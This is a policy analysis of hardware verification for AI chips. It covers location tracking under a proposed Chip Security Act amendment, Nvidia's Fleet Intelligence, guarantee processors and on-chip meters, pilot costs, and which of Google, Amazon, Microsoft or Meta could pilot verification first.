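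Google might have to do some engineering before it could comply with chip-tracking rules. If its Titan security chip signs for the whole server, a timed check shows only where Titan is, so a smuggler might be able to remove the accelerators, leave Titan behind, and still pass the check. Google designs both Titan and the accelerators, so it could make the server's signed reply list the connected accelerators.

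A legal requirement would also change how buyers respond. If only Google tracked its chips, a buyer who disliked this could go to Nvidia, but if every American company had to do it, the buyer would need to find a suitable foreign chip, such as one from Huawei. Sellers would therefore lose less demand. In the earlier example, cutting lost demand from 1% to 0.2% reduced the seller's loss from $200 a chip to $40. The requirement would also solve part of the coordination problem between companies, because none would have to go first.

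Foreign buyers might still turn to Chinese chips in large numbers. The amendment partly accounts for this by having Commerce compare American and foreign chips every year and letting it waive the tracking requirement. Commerce could do so if it decided that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security, and that its other export powers could not solve the problem.

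Sellers might also get looser export rules in return. Commerce's study would have to include any recommendations for relaxing them for chips that have tracking. If easier access to foreign markets were worth another $40 a chip to Google, the remaining loss in the example would disappear.

### Nvidia chips sold through distributors

Tracking is most useful and hardest to arrange at distributors. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smuggling usually starts with a distributor or shell company in a country such as Malaysia, where the chips arrived legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or 10,000.

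Nvidia can't write a statement about chips it doesn't control, and it may not know who the final buyer was. An audit might find the chips missing, but only after they had left the country. A timed check could give an earlier warning, because a smuggled chip would respond too slowly or not at all.

However, a chip may fail to reply simply because it is switched off or broken. If that is true of 2% of a million chips at any time, 20,000 won't reply. Google can look up why one of its own TPUs is offline, but Nvidia has to ask the customer. The amendment would give companies a reasonable time to repair the tracking before they had to report a failed check to Commerce.

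| Case | Who runs the chips? | Likely way to comply | Does the chip need to do anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs in Google's own data centre abroad | Google | Written statements | No |
| TPU system sold to a foreign buyer | The buyer | Audits at large sites, timed checks at small ones | Only for timed checks |
| Nvidia GPU sold through a distributor | A buyer Nvidia may not know | Timed checks, with audits if a chip doesn't answer | Answer timed checks, which may need new firmware |

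None of these methods shows who is using a chip. Scott complained about this gap in his opening statement on 3 December, saying there were reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Commerce's study under the amendment would cover illegal access as well as smuggling, but the tracking requirement covers only smuggling.

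### What Nvidia has said and done

Nvidia's position has changed a great deal. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the company did not endorse the Chip Security Act. At the December hearing, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). By then, Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang, 11 days after he resigned.

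Nvidia's earlier reluctance was probably not about technology. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Foster that the tracking in the bill was technically doable. Nvidia could still have opposed it out of concern that foreign customers might buy fewer chips.

On 30 November Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some customers. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the company would require it from neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates a chip's location from server measurements and communication delays, and customers can use the results in US government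 audits.

Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's chips totaled over 13 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even if each covered GPU is as fast as 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them are about 2% of that total. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which chip generations it would cover, or what would happen to operators that refused.

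At least one reseller seems willing to accept the software if it makes exports easier. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, which has customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US remote-access rules were another hurdle for honest buyers. But he said the company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. The export licence is the outside gain in the earlier formula.

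### What the cloud companies have supported

Trade associations opposed the Chip Security Act before Nvidia changed course. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represents technology companies, were among the groups that wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of technical feasibility first. Huizenga's amendment includes such a study. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, also lengthened the deadlines.

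An association's letter is weak evidence of any one member's position, because a company that sells chips through distributors could face a real cost from the rule, while one that mainly runs its own chips might hardly be affected. Membership alone would not show that Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta opposed the Act. The H100 demonstration does not show that Google supported it either, since any customer can rent Google Cloud Run. A company that has said nothing about the Act may support it, oppose it or not care.

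Amazon and Microsoft took a clearer position on another bill in 2025, reportedly supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Both companies buy very large numbers of Nvidia chips and would have been among the first to be offered them. The bill would have restricted a supplier's sales without requiring Amazon or Microsoft to add anything to their own chips, so their support is weak evidence of whether they would accept verification features.

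Nvidia lobbied successfully to keep that measure out of the previous defence bill. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks said at the December hearing that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Nvidia now says it supports "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries.

All three companies behaved roughly as one would expect from what they buy and sell. Amazon and Microsoft supported a rule whose burden would have fallen mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia held back from tracking while it still hoped to sell widely in China, then required it from some customers after halting its licensed sales there and three days before Huang had to testify to the Senate. Political pressure appears to have moved Nvidia further toward tracking than any in-house designer has moved for the sake of monitoring its own machines. But in-house designers already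 know where their machines are, so they have had less need for location verification.

Google's and Amazon's chip sales abroad will be a better test. If the final Act resembles Huizenga's amendment, its first rules will arrive at about the time Amazon plans to start selling Trainium. Amazon could then build timed location checks into the first systems it exports. Google might have to add the checks to TPU systems that foreign customers already own if those customers move or resell the systems.

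## Which verification features in-house designers could adopt first

Location checks are the verification feature closest to becoming a legal requirement, but they show only where a chip is. Features that show what a chip has done will mostly take longer because they depend more on hardware. An in-house designer could start with functions that need only software or firmware, then add a security processor beside its existing chips, and later build a meter into a new chip.

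### Readiness and lead times

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale:

- Currently deployable: a working prototype or product exists.
- Near-term: engineers still have work to do, but it needs no basic research.
- Requires R&D: the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- Speculative: there is no clear way to build it.

Billing records and physical inspections can already be used for verification, but the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, are among the least mature.

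| Feature | What the designer changes | Ansari's rating | Published lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Software or firmware | Near-term | As little as 6 months on Nvidia's chips |
| Signed usage records | Software or firmware | Near-term with commercial attestation; requires R&D if a hostile state holds the chips | No estimate |
| Security processor and enclosure | Parts beside the existing chip | Requires R&D | 2 to 3 years |
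| Meter in new silicon | The chip itself | Requires R&D | 5.5 to 8 years, including wide deployment |

Ansari did not rate signed usage records separately, so the table gives the rating for remote attestation, which those records would depend on. The six-month figure comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to Transformer. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already in use, so "near-term" now looks too cautious for location checks, at least for Nvidia.

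Ansari cites an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a built-in meter, which would take another 4 years to spread widely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for security hardware built into accelerators. That includes 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI. If work began in January 2027, the two estimates together would put completion between late 2030 and early 2035.

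A fast-growing company might have meters in most of its own fleet sooner. Suppose Google's TPU fleet doubled every nine months and every new TPU had a meter. After 18 months the fleet would be four times as large, and 75% of it would have meters. But the old chips would remain, and at 40% utilisation, the TPUs that Google owned at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a day. A verifier would need another way to check those chips for many years.

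### Features that need only software or firmware

A location check needs a protected key in the machine, firmware that signs with that key, and trusted servers nearby. The servers time the machine's signed reply, and any verifier that trusts the servers can check it.

Location checks still lack strong protection for the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart consider the checks technically straightforward, but they think existing chips are probably not secure enough against the most capable states. They estimate that better-protected chips would take at least two years. In-house designers may also have to add the key itself. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs each have their own, but it is unclear whether the TPU, Maia or MTIA does.

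Signed usage records would give a verifier much more information. A protected component would sign a summary of the logs the operator already keeps, and the verifier would compare a sample of those logs with the summary.

Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing records of this kind for AI training. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads at the start. Another key signs any code or data it loads later. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that a declared job ran as described. But the developer could run other software that keeps no records, so the auditor can't tell whether the records are complete.

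The records could include an operation count. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. But engineers added them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an adversary. They might be good enough for a pilot or for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

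Random snapshots would make falsifying records riskier. The machine would hash its memory contents at times the operator can't predict. The developer would later have to produce the matching contents, along with code and data that explain how the model changed between snapshots. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes a similar method, replaying parts of a training run from saved copies, as adding little overhead. Replaying gives statistical confidence rather than cryptographic proof.

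### A guarantee processor beside the chip

The best-developed proposal for adding security hardware to AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, described a small security processor, now usually called a guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. It would work like this:

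1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the machine and reads the data and instructions that pass through.
2. It checks a claim about the work, for example that a training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.
3. It signs a short certificate with the result. The code and data never leave the machine.
4. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the keys. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip.

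The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it. The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if a set number of authorised parties had signed it. Anyone who had studied the design and examined a sample of the hardware could check the certificates.

A company could adopt a milder form of secure enclosure first. Petrie and Aarne note that an enclosure used only for verification doesn't have to disable the chip when someone tampers with it, as long as the tampering leaves evidence. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues expect that early systems might rely on locks, seals and security cameras, which data centres can install quickly. A more secure enclosure is difficult to design because a modern accelerator gives off about 1,000 watts of heat, and air or coolant has to get through without leaving an opening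 for an attacker's probe.

The guarantee processor also has to encrypt data that leaves the enclosure. The cost of this depends on how much data passes through it:

Share of the chip's computing power = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ top speed

Petrie and Aarne assume that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, on an H100 that can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Encrypting all traffic to the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips and about 11% for all traffic to the chip's memory. A guarantee processor placed further from the chip therefore needs less computing power but can monitor less of the chip's work.

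Petrie and Aarne favour putting verification in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. They model this on Amazon's Nitro system, which already uses these cards as a security boundary. This approach would suit Trainium better than the TPU. At 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, a 144-chip Trainium server would need about 22 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so any training run of that size would have to use many servers and send data through their network cards. At the same utilisation, an Ironwood machine of 9,216 TPUs could do the run in about 68 days, and most of the traffic would travel over its internal links instead of through network cards.

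TPUs are also harder to seal in groups. A sealed group needs spare chips to keep working when one fails. Petrie and Aarne point out that this is difficult with Google's grid-like network, because a single failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a separate processor and enclosure, and another year to produce them in quantity and fit them to existing chips. Fitting them requires temporary physical access to the chips. An in-house designer has that access in its own data centres, but Nvidia would need permission from thousands of customers.

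Little hardware is public so far. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts, at less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to satisfy all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. No later FlexHEG prototype appears to be public.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration version of its network device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A cloud company could test one without changing its chips, because the device is separate from them.

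### A meter in new silicon

A built-in meter would count operations inside the chip and sign a total for each period. O'Gara and colleagues list parts that such a mechanism might need, including a secure clock and a protected power source. Without a reliable clock, an operator could count some of this quarter's operations in the next. A verifier would check the totals with the designer's public key but would also have to examine sample chips to confirm that the meters were genuine.

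Ansari compares three ways to build one. The cheapest is to adapt the existing counters. The second is to put a guarantee processor in the chip's package, which concentrates the protection in one place but creates a single point of failure. The third, designed by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is too few for a block that includes protection against physical attacks. But blocks four times as large would still use only 2% of the chip's transistors.

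Petrie designed the blocks to stop the chip when its licence runs out. An in-house designer would have little reason to start with that function, which could shut down its own data centres by mistake. It would more readily accept a meter that only reports its readings.

In-house designers have an advantage because they can build the meter for one chip family and one type of network. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chips and networks among the main challenges for hardware mechanisms, and an industry-wide agreement would still have to deal with it.

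Frequent chip releases also shorten the wait for a chip that can include a finished meter. Meta plans a new MTIA about every six months, so the average wait would be three months, compared with six for a designer with yearly releases. The design work would take just as long.

### What a location pilot would cost

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's estimate for a full location system is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the same institute, puts the cost of setting up a software system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. Ansari notes that this lower estimate was based on only several dozen servers. It must also have been based on cheaper servers, because even 48 servers would cost $1.2 million a year at the higher estimate's price of $25,000 each.

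Either amount is tiny for a hyperscaler. Alphabet's capital spending was about $52.5 billion in 2024, and $12.5 million is about 0.02% of that. The $12.5 million would buy roughly 550 Trainium3 chips at $22,500 each.

A pilot at a few sites would need far fewer servers. Twenty servers would cost $500,000 for a year. If ten engineers cost $500,000 each and outside security testers cost $2 million, the total would be $7.5 million, or $750 a chip for a pilot on 10,000 chips. Most of the work would not have to be repeated for a fleet of 2 million chips, and the same total spread across that fleet is $3.75 a chip.

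Mistakes could cost much more than the pilot itself. At $2.70 per chip-hour, a firmware update that took a million chips out of service for one hour would cost $2.7 million in lost rental revenue. A new circuit that delayed a million chips by a week would cost about $454 million. Chip teams therefore have a strong reason to refuse anything that might delay a release, even if it looks cheap. Software pilots on a few thousand chips avoid most of this risk.

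A successful pilot could also make it harder for the company to argue that a legal requirement was impractical. In the earlier example, a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of compulsory disclosure had an expected cost of $5 a chip, or $10 million over 2 million chips. That is more than the cost of the pilot itself. The main obstacles are therefore the risk to the chip schedule, the fear of setting a precedent and the lack of a customer who insists on the feature.

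### Which company could start most easily

| | Google (TPU) | Amazon (Trainium) | Microsoft (Maia) | Meta (MTIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | Keeps most chips, sells some systems | Keeps its chips, except in AI Factories; sales planned for late 2027 | Keeps its chips | Keeps its chips |
| Outside customers | Many, including Anthropic | Many, including Anthropic and OpenAI | Only through Microsoft's services | None |
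| Attestation reaching the accelerator | Yes, in Private AI Compute and the TPU 8tx | Partly: the report has no measurement of the chip's firmware | Unclear | Unclear |
| Control of the design cycle | Designs the chip, its network and the Titan security chip; relies on Broadcom and MediaTek | Designs the chip and Nitro; works with Marvell | Works with Marvell; Maia 200 was about six months late | New chip about every six months; works with Broadcom |
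| Own models on the chip | Trains and runs Gemini | Trains Nova, though Anthropic's jobs are probably larger | Runs finished models | Runs finished models |

Meta would need to consult the fewest people about a pilot, because it has no tenants whose contracts might forbid one. But a verifier would learn little from a chip that runs only already-trained models.

Amazon could probably start most easily. Outsiders can already check its attestation reports, which have room for the hash of a usage log. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, designs both Nitro and Trainium, so one organisation could add the missing firmware measurement. Amazon could test these features on one of its own Nova training jobs without permission from Anthropic or OpenAI.

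Outsiders would learn the most from Google's pilot. TPUs make up about a fifth of the world's AI computing power and train frontier models for two companies. Google could also run the same test in its own data centre and at a customer's site, to see how much evidence it loses when it gives up custody of the chips. But Google would be exposing work on Gemini, so it has the most reason to hesitate.

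TechRadar reports that Microsoft is moving to make its own chips its main hardware for AI, with a new chip, Maia 300. If Microsoft began to train large models on Maia, piloting verification features on those chips would become much more useful to a verifier.

A good pilot would test whether auditors can catch deliberate cheating. Amazon could let outside auditors choose which Trainium logs to inspect and take their own measurements of the servers' power use, while a separate Amazon team tries to hide undeclared training jobs. If the auditors found all of 20 hidden jobs, they could be 95% confident that the method misses no more than about 14% of such jobs. Finding all of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. The result would apply only to the kinds of cheating the team had tried, but that would still be more than anyone knows now about large in-house clusters.

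### Pilots and commitments so far

None of the four companies appears to have announced a pilot in which an outside verifier checks how it uses its own AI chips, and no customer is publicly known to require such a check before buying or renting them. A company could be running a confidential test, but outsiders would learn little from it. The nearest arrangement is Apple's use of Google Cloud, but it protects Apple's users and runs on Nvidia GPUs.

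Nvidia has gone further, at least on location. Voltgrid News reports that neoclouds outside the United States must now use Fleet Intelligence to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also said it would continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

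Nvidia's senior managers will be responsible for this work. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new compliance chief will answer to Huang and the board. Nvidia had not filled the post at the end of November.

Smuggling explains much of the difference between Nvidia and the in-house designers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In-house designers have not faced a comparable problem, because their chips have rarely left the companies' own buildings. A pilot of usage records would be new for Nvidia too.

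### Who could ask for a pilot

Anthropic is well placed to ask for usage records signed by Google and Amazon in a common format, because it uses very large numbers of both TPUs and Trainium chips. It could then combine the records into a total for its own training. It could keep its own count of operations and report any difference, which would give a verifier a second source. Anthropic already has a commercial reason to want attestation, but it would also have to want outsiders to see the usage records.

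Buyers of whole systems could write a verification feature into their contracts. Amazon plans to sell Trainium as an integrated package instead of as separate accelerators, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026), so a buyer could ask for a particular network card or security module in the same order. Small buyers may have little influence, though, because a company that can sell everything it makes can turn down special requests. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) gives the supply of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips as the stated limit on sales.

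Governments have more influence. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest adding attestation and tamper protection to FedRAMP, the US security standard for cloud services that federal agencies use. Governments could also require both features in chips bought for high-security work. Google is already aiming the TPU 8tx at governments and regulated businesses, according to TechRadar, so it would have a product to offer. If such a requirement decided who won a $1 billion contract, Google would stand to earn $329 million at Google Cloud's 32.9% operating margin, far more than the $7.5 million cost of a pilot. These requirements would not influence Meta, which does not sell cloud services.

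A government buyer can't easily ask for a feature that has no agreed definition. Petrie and colleagues note that suitable standards often don't exist, for example for tamper protection on AI chips. They suggest building on open designs such as Caliptra. A government could pay for a small pilot to find out what a realistic standard would require.

Such a requirement would mainly give the buyer evidence about the machines that do its work, whereas an agreement between states would need evidence about all the other machines. The US government could narrow that gap by inviting experts from another country to observe a pilot, perhaps with a test model that contained no commercial secrets.

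### Whether the results would carry over to Nvidia chips

A pilot on Trainium or TPUs would be more valuable if others could reuse the results on Nvidia's chips, which provide most of the world's AI computing power. The equipment outside the accelerator would carry over best. The same servers can time a reply from any chip, and the same network devices and power sensors can work on different clusters with some adjustment. Auditors could also reuse their rules for choosing logs and their tests with hidden jobs.

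Amazon's network cards are a promising way to extend verification from its own chips to Nvidia's. Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon is replacing the network cards in Nvidia's NVL72 systems with its own. If Amazon put a guarantee processor in a Nitro card for its Trainium chips, it might later use a similar card with Nvidia GPUs. The processor could work largely without access to the accelerator's internals, so Amazon would need less help from Nvidia.

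Functions inside the chip would not transfer as easily. Nvidia controls its own firmware and counters, and a classifier trained on one chip's power use might be less accurate on another's. An enclosure designed for one cooling system might not fit another. Google's methods for its 9,216-chip machines would also need changes for Nvidia racks with 72 GPUs.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could avoid some of these problems by including Nvidia chips in the pilot from the start. Meta trains its most advanced models on Nvidia hardware, so a verifier would learn far more from this than from a pilot on its own MTIA chips.
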